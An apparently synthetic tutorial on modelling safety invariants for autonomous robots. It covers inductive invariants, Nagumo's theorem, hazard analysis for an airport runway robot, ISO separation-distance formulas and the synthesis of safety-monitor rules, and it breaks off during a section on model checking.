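# Modelling safety invariants in autonomous systems

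## What a safety invariant is and why it needs a model

A safety invariant is a condition on a system's state that must always hold, such as "the robot never touches a person while moving." *Constraint-Driven Synthesis of Hyper Petri Nets* (Figat and Pinto, 2026) names two kinds that are common in robotics: a resource such as battery charge must stay above a critical level, and the machine must never carry out two incompatible actions at once.

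Such a condition is hard to check because it must hold at all times. A robot can run for a thousand hours without an accident and have one in the next hour. Figat and Pinto observe that simulation and testing cover only a small part of what a robot might do, and that the strength of the evidence depends on which scenarios the experts choose. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, also judge testing and simulation insufficient on their own for autonomous robots. Covering every case requires reasoning about a model, which is a description of the robot and its surroundings precise enough to define the full set of cases.

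### States, models and a trolley

A trolley rolls along a straight track towards a wall. It is d metres from the wall and moving at v metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most b metres per second in each second, where b is a constant. The pair (d, v) is the trolley's state, meaning the values of all the model's variables at one moment.

A model consists of the possible states together with a rule for how they change. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, describes an algorithm in this way, as a set of states, a set of initial states and a relation that fixes which state can follow which. (Lamport adds a formula for what must eventually happen.) For a moving machine, differential equations take the place of the relation. The trolley needs two:

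d′ = −v and v′ = a, where a ≥ −b and v ≥ 0

The prime stands for a rate of change. The distance shrinks at a rate equal to the speed, and the speed changes at the acceleration a, which the controller picks. The model includes the limit v ≥ 0 because brakes stop a trolley without pushing it backwards.

A state that satisfies the safety invariant is safe, and one that violates it is unsafe, or catastrophic. For the trolley, the obvious invariant is d > 0. Anyone can sort states into safe and unsafe without knowing how the trolley moves, but the sorting alone is little help in predicting whether it will crash. Figat and Pinto point out that a configuration can satisfy every logical constraint and still be unreachable when the system runs. Conversely, some of the trolley's safe states can be reached but lead straight to a crash.

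### Safety and liveness

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of properties that one has to prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example "the trolley never hits the wall". A liveness property states that something must happen, for example "the trolley eventually reaches the loading bay".

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. If an execution violates a safety property, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair it. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of states. For example, however long the trolley has taken, it may still reach the bay. Alpern and Schneider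 also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The trolley reaches the bay within a minute" is a safety property, even though it sounds like a promise of something good, because if the trolley has not arrived after a minute, nothing it does later can correct the failure.

Alpern and Schneider write that safety is proved with an invariance argument, which the trolley will illustrate below, and liveness with a well-foundedness argument, which typically shows that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall for ever. A useful robot needs both properties, since a trolley that never moves still satisfies d > 0. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (Berkane, 2020) gives a less trivial example of safety without guaranteed liveness. Its controller keeps a simple mobile robot out of smooth-edged obstacles whatever steering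 law it starts from, but the robot can come to rest against an obstacle when the steering law points it squarely into the surface. If the obstacles are round, this happens only from exceptional starting positions, but the safety proof does not establish whether the robot reaches its target.

Some safety properties, such as "the trolley sounds its horn before it first moves off", concern the order of events and so do not look like conditions on a state. Lamport asserted in a 1977 paper that extra variables can turn any safety property into an invariant. For the trolley, one variable records whether the horn has sounded and another records whether the trolley has moved. The invariant is then "the horn has sounded, or the trolley has not yet moved".

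### Two things called an invariant

Suppose the trolley is moving at 1 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². It is 0.1 m from the wall, so the condition d > 0 holds. Even if the driver brakes as hard as possible, the trolley hits the wall about a tenth of a second later at 0.89 m/s, so no choice of control can prevent the collision.

The missing ingredient is the stopping distance. Full braking from speed v takes v/b seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so the trolley covers v²/(2b) metres before it stops. At 1 m/s that is 0.5 m, and at 2 m/s it is already 2 m. This suggests a stronger condition:

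d ≥ v²/(2b)

Full braking preserves the invariant. Let h be the spare distance, d − v²/(2b). During full braking, d and the stopping distance v²/(2b) both fall at the rate v, so h stays constant and a trolley that has room to stop continues to have room.

People use the word "invariant" for two kinds of condition, which causes a good deal of confusion. In the looser sense, an invariant is true in every state the system actually reaches. An inductive invariant meets Lamport's stricter test that a step from any state satisfying the condition, even a state no execution can reach, must end in a state that also satisfies it. If the controller always brakes in time, d > 0 is an invariant in the looser sense, but it is not inductive. The state with d = 0.1 and v = 1 satisfies d > 0, and a step from it can violate that condition, even though a well-controlled trolley never gets into that state.

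The stricter test is worth the trouble because it is local. To check directly that d > 0 holds in all reachable states, one would first have to know the reachable states, over an unlimited time. To check an inductive invariant, one looks at a single step, or a single instant of motion, from an arbitrary state that satisfies it. The proof then consists of three duties, which Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, set out for their theorem prover:

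1. The inductive invariant holds at the start.
2. Every step or motion that the model allows preserves it.
3. It implies the condition one wanted in the first place.

The trolley starts at rest, 3 m from the wall, with a simple controller that allows any acceleration while h is positive and applies the brakes fully as soon as h falls to zero. At the start h is 3, so the condition h ≥ 0 holds. Since h changes continuously, it cannot become negative without passing through zero, and full braking then keeps it at zero. This also guarantees the wanted condition, d ≥ 0, because d is at least v²/(2b), which is never negative. Moreover, d can be zero only if v is zero, so in the worst case the trolley comes to rest just touching the wall. A designer who wants a gap can add a safety margin, for instance d ≥ v²/(2b) + 0.05, which makes the trolley brake correspondingly earlier.

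A candidate can fail any one of the duties while passing the other two:

| Candidate condition | Holds at the start | Motion preserves it | Rules out a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| d > 0 | yes | no | yes |
| v ≥ 0 | yes | yes | no |
| d ≥ v²/(2b) and d ≤ 2 | no | yes | yes |
| d ≥ v²/(2b) | yes | yes | yes |

Quesel and colleagues study nearly the same problem with a car that must halt at or before a stop sign. For a car at position p with speed v and braking power B, and a sign at S, they always allow braking but allow acceleration only while p + v²/(2B) < S. Their model interrupts the motion at the moment the car reaches this limit. A controller that checks the car's state only every so many milliseconds has to leave more room.

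Roboticists call states such as d = 0.1 and v = 1 inevitable collision states. The paper *Inevitable collision states* introduced the term for states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle 2 m from a large wall at 100 km/h, which would have to brake at about twenty times the acceleration of gravity to stop in time. For a point mass on a line, the region of inevitable collision grows with the square of the speed, as in the trolley's formula. In other cases it can have an odd shape. LaValle imagines a small aircraft that flies into a cave of winding corridors where no action can avoid a collision. The region then includes every state inside the cave and every state from which the aircraft can no longer avoid flying in.

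### Nagumo's condition

The argument about h was an instance of a general theorem published by Nagumo (1942). By this theorem, a system can never leave a set of states if, at every point on the set's boundary, its motion points inwards or along the boundary. A set that the system cannot leave is called forward invariant, and it is the continuous-time counterpart of an inductive invariant.

For a system x′ = f(x), where x is the state and f(x) its velocity, Berkane states the theorem with tangent cones. The tangent cone T(x) contains, roughly, all directions that lead from x into the set or along its edge. A closed set (one that includes its own boundary) is forward invariant if and only if

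f(x) ∈ T(x) for every x on the boundary

Every direction is permissible inside the set, so the condition needs checking only on the boundary. Where the boundary is smooth, the condition reduces to ν(x) · f(x) ≤ 0, where ν(x) is the unit vector pointing straight out of the set at x.

In practice one often describes the set by a function h that is zero on the boundary and positive inside. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) uses this form of the theorem, which comes down to

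∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 wherever h(x) = 0

provided that the gradient ∇h, the list of slopes of h in each variable, does not vanish on the boundary. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Barrier functions develop this idea into a design method.

For the trolley, h = d − v²/(2b) has slopes 1 in d and −v/b in v. Under full braking, d and v change at the rates −v and −b. Multiplying each slope by its rate and adding the results gives −v + v = 0, so the state slides along the boundary until the trolley is at rest. For d ≥ 0, the slopes are 1 and 0, so the sum is −v, which is negative at any speed above zero. The motion therefore points outwards and the condition fails, as it should.

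The theorem's condition is both necessary and sufficient, so a set that fails the check is not forward invariant, and one has to change the set or the controller. The theorem also assumes that each starting state has exactly one future. The equation x′ = √|x| violates this assumption, because a system that starts at x = 0 may stay there forever or leave along x = t²/4. The set x ≤ 0 passes the check because the velocity at zero is zero, yet the system can leave the set.

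For some shapes, routine computation can check Nagumo's condition. *Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) gives the example of a linear system x′ = Ax and an ellipsoid of states xᵀPx ≤ 1. The condition is then equivalent to a single matrix inequality, AᵀP + PA ⪯ 0, and a standard optimisation method can search for a matrix P that satisfies it.

### Sets that a controller can keep

So far the controller was fixed, but a designer usually starts with a machine and a range of possible commands, and wants to know from which states the machine can be kept safe. A set of states is controlled invariant if, from any state in it, some allowed control input can always keep the system in the set. Such sets are also called viable sets (*On Robust Controlled Invariants for Continuous-time Monotone Systems*, 2024). Nagumo's theorem extends to them with one change: at each boundary point, it is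 enough that some allowed input keeps the motion from pointing outwards. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) relies on this version.

The states with d ≥ v²/(2b) form a controlled invariant set, because full braking always keeps the trolley inside it. Accelerating at the boundary would take the trolley out of the set, but the definition requires only that some available input keeps it in. This is also the largest such set that avoids a crash, since full braking from any state outside it can't stop the trolley in time. The definition includes the limits on the input, so the set depends on how hard the trolley can brake. If the maximum deceleration is halved to 0.5 m/s², the trolley needs 1 m to stop from 1 m/s.

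The reference page *Set Invariance and Constrained Control* states that a controller can guarantee that its constraints will always hold if and only if the state lies in a controlled invariant set. If bounded disturbances act on the system, the controller must be able to keep the state in the set despite them.

Whether a set is controlled invariant depends on the model. Berkane's robot obeys x′ = u, so the controller sets the velocity directly and the robot can stop instantly. In that model, d ≥ 0 is a controlled invariant set without any allowance for stopping distance. If the same robot had mass and limited brakes, d ≥ 0 would no longer be controlled invariant, even though the wall and the desired condition would be the same.

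Sometimes no suitable set exists, and the condition has to be weakened. If the wall is replaced by a person who may walk into the trolley, no braking policy can guarantee d > 0. For robots among moving obstacles, *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* uses a weaker but achievable condition called passive motion safety, which requires the robot to be at rest if a collision takes place. "Never touches a person while moving" is a condition of this kind.

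### From program proofs to control theory

The three proof duties come from computer science. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) traces program proof to three papers, by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) gave each connection in a program's flow of control a proposition that must hold whenever the program takes that connection. Hoare turned the method into rules that follow the structure of the program text, so that the proof of a long statement splits into proofs of its parts.

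Lamport extended Floyd's method to several processes that run at once, which can interleave in too many orders to test exhaustively. In the worked example, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The safety condition is that the number of messages never drops below zero or exceeds the buffer's capacity. Like d > 0, this condition is true of the program but not inductive. If the buffer is full and the producer has already passed its check for free space, the condition holds, but the producer's next step breaks it. Lamport's proof therefore has to include each process's position in its code, much as the trolley's proof has to include speed.

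Control theory developed the same idea for continuous motion. Mathematicians rediscovered Nagumo's theorem around 1970, and control theorists studied controlled invariant sets, first for linear systems and later for general ones. Tools such as KeYmaera, the prover that Quesel and colleagues describe, combine the two approaches. KeYmaera uses Floyd-style inductive invariants for a controller's repeated decisions, and for differential equations it can check that the motion points into the candidate set.

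### What a proof about a model establishes

Not every model supports a proof. Luckcuck and colleagues distinguish formal methods, which are mathematically based techniques for specifying and verifying systems, from non-formal and semi-formal ones. A semi-formal model has some fixed notation but leaves part of its meaning to the reader. A typical example is a diagram of the robot's tasks. A team goes through it with guide words such as "too late" or "none" and asks what would happen if each message went wrong in that way. This is a good way to find hazards, but an arrow from "driving" to "stopped" labelled "brake" doesn't specify how long braking takes or how far the trolley rolls in that time, so the team can't use the diagram to prove a distance.

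A formal model has exact semantics, meaning that each expression has one defined effect. In the notation of Quesel and colleagues, a variable stays constant unless the model specifies how it changes, and if the model allows a choice between braking and accelerating, the proof must cover both. This precision allows a computer to check the proof. It also makes omissions matter, because a model with no term for a slippery floor describes a floor that is never slippery.

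A proof about such a model covers every behaviour the model allows, over unlimited time, which testing cannot do, but it does not cover behaviour the model leaves out. Quesel and colleagues warn that a model should rule out behaviour only if the real system cannot produce it. For example, adding d ≥ 0 to the trolley's equations of motion, next to v ≥ 0, would make it trivial to prove that the trolley never passes the wall, because the model would exclude that motion.

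A model's numbers can also be wrong. Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, notes that disturbances act on real systems and that a model can only approximate them. Suppose the trolley approaches the wall at 1 m/s and brakes at exactly 0.5 m, as the proof permits. If worn brakes deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s², the trolley hits the wall at 0.45 m/s. It hits at the same speed if the brakes deliver the full 1 m/s² but respond a tenth of a second late. The proof is still correct in both cases, but it applies only to a trolley that brakes at 1 m/s² without delay.

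A proof also does not establish that the condition was the right one to prove. A trolley that provably never hits the wall may still run over someone's foot if the model does not include feet. Quesel and colleagues count the need to find and formalise suitable safety properties among the main benefits of formal verification, but these properties have to come from an analysis of the hazards, not from the prover.

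## Deriving invariants from hazards, standards and recorded behaviour

The trolley's safety condition, that it must not hit the wall, was obvious. A robot that works on an airport runway at night has no such obvious condition, so its designers must first look for hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm. They then try to restate each hazard as a condition on quantities the robot can measure.

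### Guide words on an airport runway

The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends that airports measure the brightness of their runway lights every month. Workers typically do this between 1 and 4 a.m., and the glare can strain their eyes. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, studied 4MOB, a prototype robot that the French company Sterela was developing to take over the work. The robot has four-wheel drive and a light sensor that sticks out to one side and passes 15 to 20 cm above the lamps at up to 1.4 m/s. An operator supervises it on a tablet from the end of the runway but cannot see it in the dark.

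To find the hazards, Masson used HAZOP-UML, a technique from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS. It joins HAZOP, a long-established method of hazard analysis, to the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for diagrams of software. The analysis has four steps:

1. The analysts draw how people will use the robot. A sequence diagram lists the messages between operator and robot in order: the operator loads a map, defines the mission and starts it, the robot drives to the runway and follows the line of lights, and so on. The analysts also write down the conditions that must hold before, during and after each use.
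2. They apply a fixed list of guide words, such as "no" and "other than", to every message and condition. Each pairing describes a deviation from the plan.
3. For each deviation that makes sense, they record its effect, its severity and a recommendation.
4. They collect the harmful effects into a list of hazards.

Three rows from the 4MOB analysis, all of high severity, show how this works:

| Message | Guide word | Deviation | Effect | Recommendation |
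|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load map | Other than | The operator loads the wrong map | The robot may drive through a prohibited zone | Mark the zones physically and monitor the distance to them |
| Move to runway 1 | Other than | The robot goes to another runway | It may work on a runway that is open for landing | The control tower validates the mission and the operator checks the runway |
| Follow line | No | The robot does not follow the line of lights | It may hit a light | Build in collision avoidance |

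The 4MOB diagrams contained 47 messages and 24 conditions. Applying the guide words to these produced 1,623 deviations, about 23 per message or condition. The analysts interpreted 226 of the deviations and gave 97 of them a severity above zero. From these they extracted ten hazards.

Most of the effort therefore goes into deviations that turn out not to matter. Masson limits the work by choosing how much detail to draw, and Sterela extended its requirements software to generate part of the tables. However, guide words are not applied to messages left out of the drawings, so less detail can mean missed deviations. The method concentrates on hazards that arise during operation and leaves sharp edges and electric shocks to other analyses.

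### From ten hazards to four invariants

A monitor is a component, separate from the main controller, that observes the robot and acts when the robot is about to break a safety invariant. The monitor could handle only four of the ten hazards. Operating rules dealt with five others; for instance, the control tower has to confirm that nobody else will use the runway. The mechanical design dealt with the last one, debris falling onto the runway.

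| Hazard | Safety invariant | What the monitor observes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous velocity | The robot never exceeds its maximum linear or angular speed | Speed |
| Nobody can clear the runway | The robot's location is known at all times | Time since communication failed, and whether the robot is moving |
| Movement in an unauthorised zone | The robot never enters a prohibited zone | Distance to the zone, and whether the robot is moving |
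| Collision | The robot never collides with an obstacle, including a light | Position and height of obstacles, and whether the robot is moving |

The first row needs almost no translation, since "too fast" becomes v < v_max once someone chooses v_max. The second row took more work. The runway must be clear if a plane has to make an emergency landing, and the first plan was for the robot to drive itself off. To rely on that plan, Sterela would have had to certify everything the robot needs to drive off, including navigation, sensors, motors and battery. The robot cannot measure its battery charge precisely, so it might run out of power before it leaves the runway.

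Masson therefore proposed that the operator fetch the robot, which the operator has enough time to do if they know where it is. The robot regularly transmits its location, which the analysis assumes is correct. The operator can then lose track of the robot only if it keeps moving after communication fails, because a robot that stops at once is still at its last reported position. The requirement that the robot be able to clear the runway thus became a rule that it must not move without communication, which the monitor can check with a clock and a speed reading.

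The new condition isn't equivalent to the old one. It protects an approaching plane only if an operator is available and can reach the robot in time, which operating rules must address. No step of HAZOP-UML produces such a reformulation. Masson states that no method existed for it and that people had to do it by hand, using their expertise. An earlier list of invariants for the same robot, on LAAS-CNRS's *Case studies* page, shows how much the resulting invariants can vary. It forbids the robot from travelling a long distance without communication but allows a short one. It also includes "the robot must not fall", whereas in the thesis an operating rule covers falls during loading and unloading.

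The collision invariant had to account for the robot passing its sensor over the lights that it must not hit. Two laser scanners low on the platform could detect an obstacle but could not distinguish a lamp from a person, so a third scanner, which detects only taller obstacles, was added to the sensor's arm. Masson also counts contact as catastrophic only while the robot is moving, since an operator may walk up to a stationary robot and touch it. Once the four invariants were defined, a synthesis tool could work out when the monitor should intervene.

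### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the losses that a team wants to prevent. The analysts draw a diagram of who controls what: the operator commands the robot's software, the software commands the brakes, and measurements flow back. They then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

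- The controller does not give it when the situation requires it.
- The controller gives it in a situation where it causes harm.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller ends it too soon or keeps it up too long.

For 4MOB's stop command, the first case would be a robot that receives no stop command as it nears a prohibited zone. The second would be a stop command that leaves the robot standing on a runway a plane needs. Analysts searching for deviations can miss the second case, because every message may have gone as planned. But HAZOP-UML requires them to examine each message of a mission, including routine ones, such as loading a map, that a diagram of control loops may leave out.

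Negating an unsafe control action gives a constraint on the controller. For the trolley, "the controller does not brake when the wall is near" becomes "the controller must brake when the wall is near". This constraint is not yet an invariant because it does not define "near". The definition comes from the stopping distance v²/(2b), which is derived from the model of motion and not from either method of hazard analysis.

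### From an English sentence to a formula

Even a well-chosen requirement can change meaning when someone formalises it. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) tries to prevent this with a restricted form of English called FRETish. Each sentence has fixed slots for the scope, condition, component, probability, timing and response. Only the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory. Because each slot has a defined meaning, the tool can translate the sentence into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time.

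Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, followed one requirement through this process for a wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. In English, the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. In FRETish, this became:

whenever too_close agilex_agent shall (eventually) satisfy stopped

FRET translated it into the formula

G (too_close → F stopped)

where G means "at every moment from now on" and F means "now or at some later moment". The arrow means "if ... then".

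The formula replaces the requirement's "immediately" with "eventually". FRET can express time limits, but the program that checked the robot's safety software could not handle them, a limitation the team acknowledged. A robot that hits a barrel and stops a minute later therefore satisfies the formula. By Alpern and Schneider's definitions, the change turns a safety property into a liveness property.

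Formalising the sentence also did not check whether 5 cm was enough. A vehicle that brakes at 1 m/s² can stop within 5 cm only from speeds up to about 0.32 m/s, and the requirement does not specify a speed.

The proof showed that if the software believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes that the robot has stopped. Whether those beliefs match the world depends on the laser sensor and the brakes. Benjumea and colleagues tested this in a laboratory by moving obstacles in front of the robot, which stopped every time it detected one within the threshold.

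### A distance written into a standard

Standards give designers of factory robots a ready-made invariant for speed and separation monitoring, which lets people and robots share a workspace by making the robot slow down or stop as a person approaches. Its formula first appeared in the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066. ISO (2025) moved most of that document's requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications and cells. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found the method in clause 5.14.5 and the formulas in Annex L. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard must follow it.

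The invariant is that the distance between a person and a moving robot never falls below the protective separation distance:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The terms below follow the specification's definitions, as quoted in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021). The numbers come from an example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, and the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.2 s to react and another 0.5 s to stop, braking at 2 m/s².

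| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) = 1.12 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it begins to brake | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 1.0² / (2 × 2.0) = 0.25 m |
| C | Distance a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.33 m together with Z_d and Z_r |
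| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | Included above |
| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Included above |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.90 m |

The braking term is v²/(2b), as for the trolley. The person's own movement adds far more distance, because the obstacle is now walking towards the machine. Every extra 0.1 s of reaction time adds 0.26 m, so a robot with a slower computer or a larger neural network needs more floor space. If the brakes delivered only half the assumed deceleration, the distance would grow to 2.95 m.

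Designers can also solve the formula for the robot's speed when the available distance is fixed. Yang and colleagues imagine a workstation with only 1.5 m available. The example robot can't work there at 1 m/s, but it could at about 0.72 m/s. The alternatives to slowing the robot are better brakes, better-placed sensors, a smaller shared area or a fence.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, write the same rule as a speed limit that changes with distance. For a UR10e industrial arm, they use a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², a minimum distance of 0.25 m and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s. The arm may then move towards the person at up to 1.41 m/s from 2 m away and up to 0.56 m/s from 1 m away, and it must be at rest at 0.49 m.

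The robot loses much of its working time by following this rule. In a 15,000-second simulation with recorded human movements, a controller that followed the rule averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. Another controller, which predicted the closest approach from the person's acceleration and could leave its path, completed 994 laps. The difference arises partly because the rule cautiously assumes that the person keeps walking at constant speed and that the closest approach comes only after the robot has stopped.

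Many factory cells use a simpler arrangement. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at its normal speed while both are empty. When a person enters the warning field, the permitted speed falls in proportion to their remaining distance from the protective field, reaching zero at its edge.

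The standard fixes the form of the invariant, but engineers still supply the numbers. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), which studies a smaller robot arm, assumes that a person moves at 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. If the arm brakes evenly, the study's values give a protective distance of about 0.35 m. A walking speed of 1.6 m/s would raise that to about 0.53 m. The shorter distance protects people only if nobody moves faster than 0.8 m/s.

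The stopping time of some machines is hard to determine. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a related formula from ISO 13855, S = K·T + C, to work out where to place a light curtain in front of a walking robot. K is the person's approach speed and T is the total time the system needs to stop. A humanoid must keep its balance while it stops, so T depends on where it is in its stride and on the software that balances it. The study therefore uses the longest stopping time measured, and does not present the result as a certified distance. If the robot can also walk towards the curtain, its speed has to be added to the person's.

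A minimum distance is the wrong invariant for a task that requires contact. For such tasks, the standard allows power and force limiting, which restricts how hard the robot may press or strike. Yang and colleagues estimate the highest permissible relative speed for a brief impact as F_max/√(kμ), where F_max is the force limit for the body part, k is its stiffness, and μ is the combined effective mass of the body part (m_H) and the robot (m_R), 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R). The estimate is a starting point for design and does not replace contact tests.

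### Regularities in recorded behaviour

A robot that has run for months leaves logs, and software can search them for conditions that always held. Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues developed for ordinary computer programs, is the best-known tool of this kind. It records the values of variables while a program runs and tests them against a list of templates, such as "x is constant", "x ≤ y" or "y = ax + b". It discards every candidate invariant that a recorded value contradicts and reports the remaining ones that are unlikely to be coincidences.

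Jiang, Elbaum and Detweiler (2016), in *Inferring and monitoring invariants in robotic systems*, adapted invariant inference to robots. Their method searches the messages that a robot's software components exchange for patterns suited to robots, including spatial and temporal ones, and generates a monitor that checks for violations. They tried it on two unmanned aircraft systems. Nobody has to write the conditions by hand, and the monitor may detect a fault that was missing from the hazard analysis.

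Such a tool finds conditions that held in every recorded state. These are weaker than either meaning of "invariant" introduced earlier, because the robot may be able to reach states that were not recorded. Suppose that the trolley's logs never show a speed above 1.2 m/s. This may be because the brakes can't cope with a higher speed, or because nobody ever requested one. In the second case, a monitor that enforces the limit stops the trolley unnecessarily. An inferred limit can also be too loose. If the trolley has regularly approached the wall too fast without hitting it, the tool will report the dangerous speed as normal.

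Many regularities also hold only part of the time. For example, an aircraft keeps a steady height while hovering but not while landing. In *Probabilistic Conditional System Invariant Generation with Bayesian Inference*, Stein, Elbaum and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier tools could not capture how invariants depend on the robot's state or handle uncertainty in its measurements. Their method attaches conditions and probabilities to the invariants it finds. A probabilistic invariant may be a good basis for an alarm, but it is not a requirement that must always hold.

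A log without failures is weak evidence of safety. Yang and colleagues cite the rule of three: after n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. For 300 runs, that is 1%. But runs from the same day share lighting, calibration and operators, so they provide less information than independent runs. If the 300 runs come from 15 sessions of 20 runs each, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within sessions, they are equivalent to about 103 independent runs, and the bound rises to roughly 3%. A mined invariant deserves even less confidence, because the tool selected it from many candidates after seeing the data.

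One remedy is to try to violate the candidate invariants. CPS-VO's *Automated Specification Extraction and Testing of Autonomous Systems* describes a loop in which software mines invariants from test data, generates new tests to break them, and keeps the ones it could not break. People still have to decide whether violating a remaining invariant would hurt anybody, as they do for candidates that language models propose.

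### When stopping is not safe

The monitors described so far mostly respond to danger by stopping the robot, but a stopped robot can still do harm. Hartmann and colleagues describe quasi-static contact, in which a machine clamps part of a person's body so that it cannot recoil. If the brakes then lock the arm in place, the person stays trapped. In Michigan in 1984, an industrial robot pinned a die-casting operator against a steel pole, and he later died. The invariant "never touches a person while moving" holds even when a stationary robot is trapping someone. Designers therefore need another condition, such as a limit on clamping force, and a way to free the person. ISO 10218-2 has a clause on moving a robot without drive power.

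Where a robot stops also matters. Benjumea and colleagues point out that their inspection robot may not be safe if it stops near a hazardous location, and that a full safety argument would have to define safe states and recovery procedures. Stopping on the runway is acceptable for 4MOB only because an operator can collect it.

Self-driving cars face the same choice in traffic. A car that stops in its lane after a minor collision may cause another one, so pulling over is often the better response. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. According to Yang and colleagues, the robotaxi's perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over when the car should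 have stayed where it was. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds after a collision.

Pulling over was a reasonable rule for the collision that the software inferred had happened. A better invariant for this case would have been "The car must not move while a person may be underneath it", but a monitor can enforce this only if the car can detect that a person may be there and stays still when the evidence is uncertain.

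## Finite-state models and the synthesis of safety rules

The four invariants for the 4MOB runway robot state what must never happen, but not when a monitor should act or what it should do. Braking only after the robot has exceeded its speed limit is too late, so the monitor needs rules of the form "in this situation, trigger that intervention", where an intervention is an action available to the monitor, such as braking or blocking a command.

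LAAS-CNRS, the laboratory that developed HAZOP-UML, also developed the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) to work out safety rules automatically. Its paper *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* describes the usual practice as ad hoc, with monitors that can often intervene only by cutting the power irreversibly. SMOF uses a finite-state model, in which the system has a limited number of states, so a computer can go through all of them. It could not go through every possible value of a continuously varying speed one by one.

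### From measurements to classes

To represent speed in a finite-state model, an engineer divides its range into classes. One boundary is the invariant's maximum speed, v_max, and a second is v_max minus a safety margin.

| Class of v | Speed | Kind of state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below v_max − margin | Safe |
| 1 | From v_max − margin up to v_max | Warning |
| 2 | v_max or more | Catastrophic |

A warning state is safe but can lead to a catastrophic state in one step. SMOF identifies warning states automatically by listing every state that has a transition into a catastrophic one. The journal paper *SMOF* bases the whole method on these margins. Without a margin, every permitted state would be one step from a catastrophic one, and the monitor would have to brake all the time.

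The size of the margin comes from a worst-case calculation outside the model. Suppose the limit is 1.4 m/s, the robot can accelerate at 1 m/s², and the brakes take effect 0.2 s after the speed crosses the threshold. The speed can rise by another 0.2 m/s in that time, so the monitor must trigger the brakes before the robot reaches 1.2 m/s. The finite-state model contains none of these numbers, only an assumption about when braking works.

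### The smallest model

Masson models 4MOB's speed invariant with three declarations:

1. The speed v starts in class 0. In each step it stays in its class or moves up or down by one, so it cannot jump from 0 to 2.
2. Class 2 is catastrophic. SMOF treats catastrophic states as irreversible, so the model contains no way out of them.
3. Braking prevents v from rising in the next step, provided that v was 0 in the state just before the brakes came on.

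The proviso in the third line represents inertia. When the speed has only just left class 0, the whole margin remains, but after some time in class 1 the speed may be just below v_max, and braking would be too late. The proviso applies to the step in which the monitor turns the brakes on, and they stay effective until they are turned off.

Without a monitor, the speed can go from 0 to 1 to 2. The only warning state is v = 1 and the only intervention is braking, so the monitor can either do nothing or brake whenever v = 1. SMOF returns the braking rule. The speed can enter class 1 only from class 0, so the brakes always come on in time, and the speed can then only stay in class 1 or fall. In the terms used for the trolley, "v is below 2, and the brakes are effective whenever v is 1" is an inductive invariant that rules out class 2.

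### Three formulas for a model checker

SMOF relies on the model checker NuSMV. A model checker takes a finite model and a formula and determines whether the formula holds on every path through the model. In principle, it starts from the initial state and repeatedly adds every state reachable in one step until no new states appear. This process ends because the number of states is finite, even though the paths can be infinitely long. If the checker finds a catastrophic state, it can report a path that leads to it.

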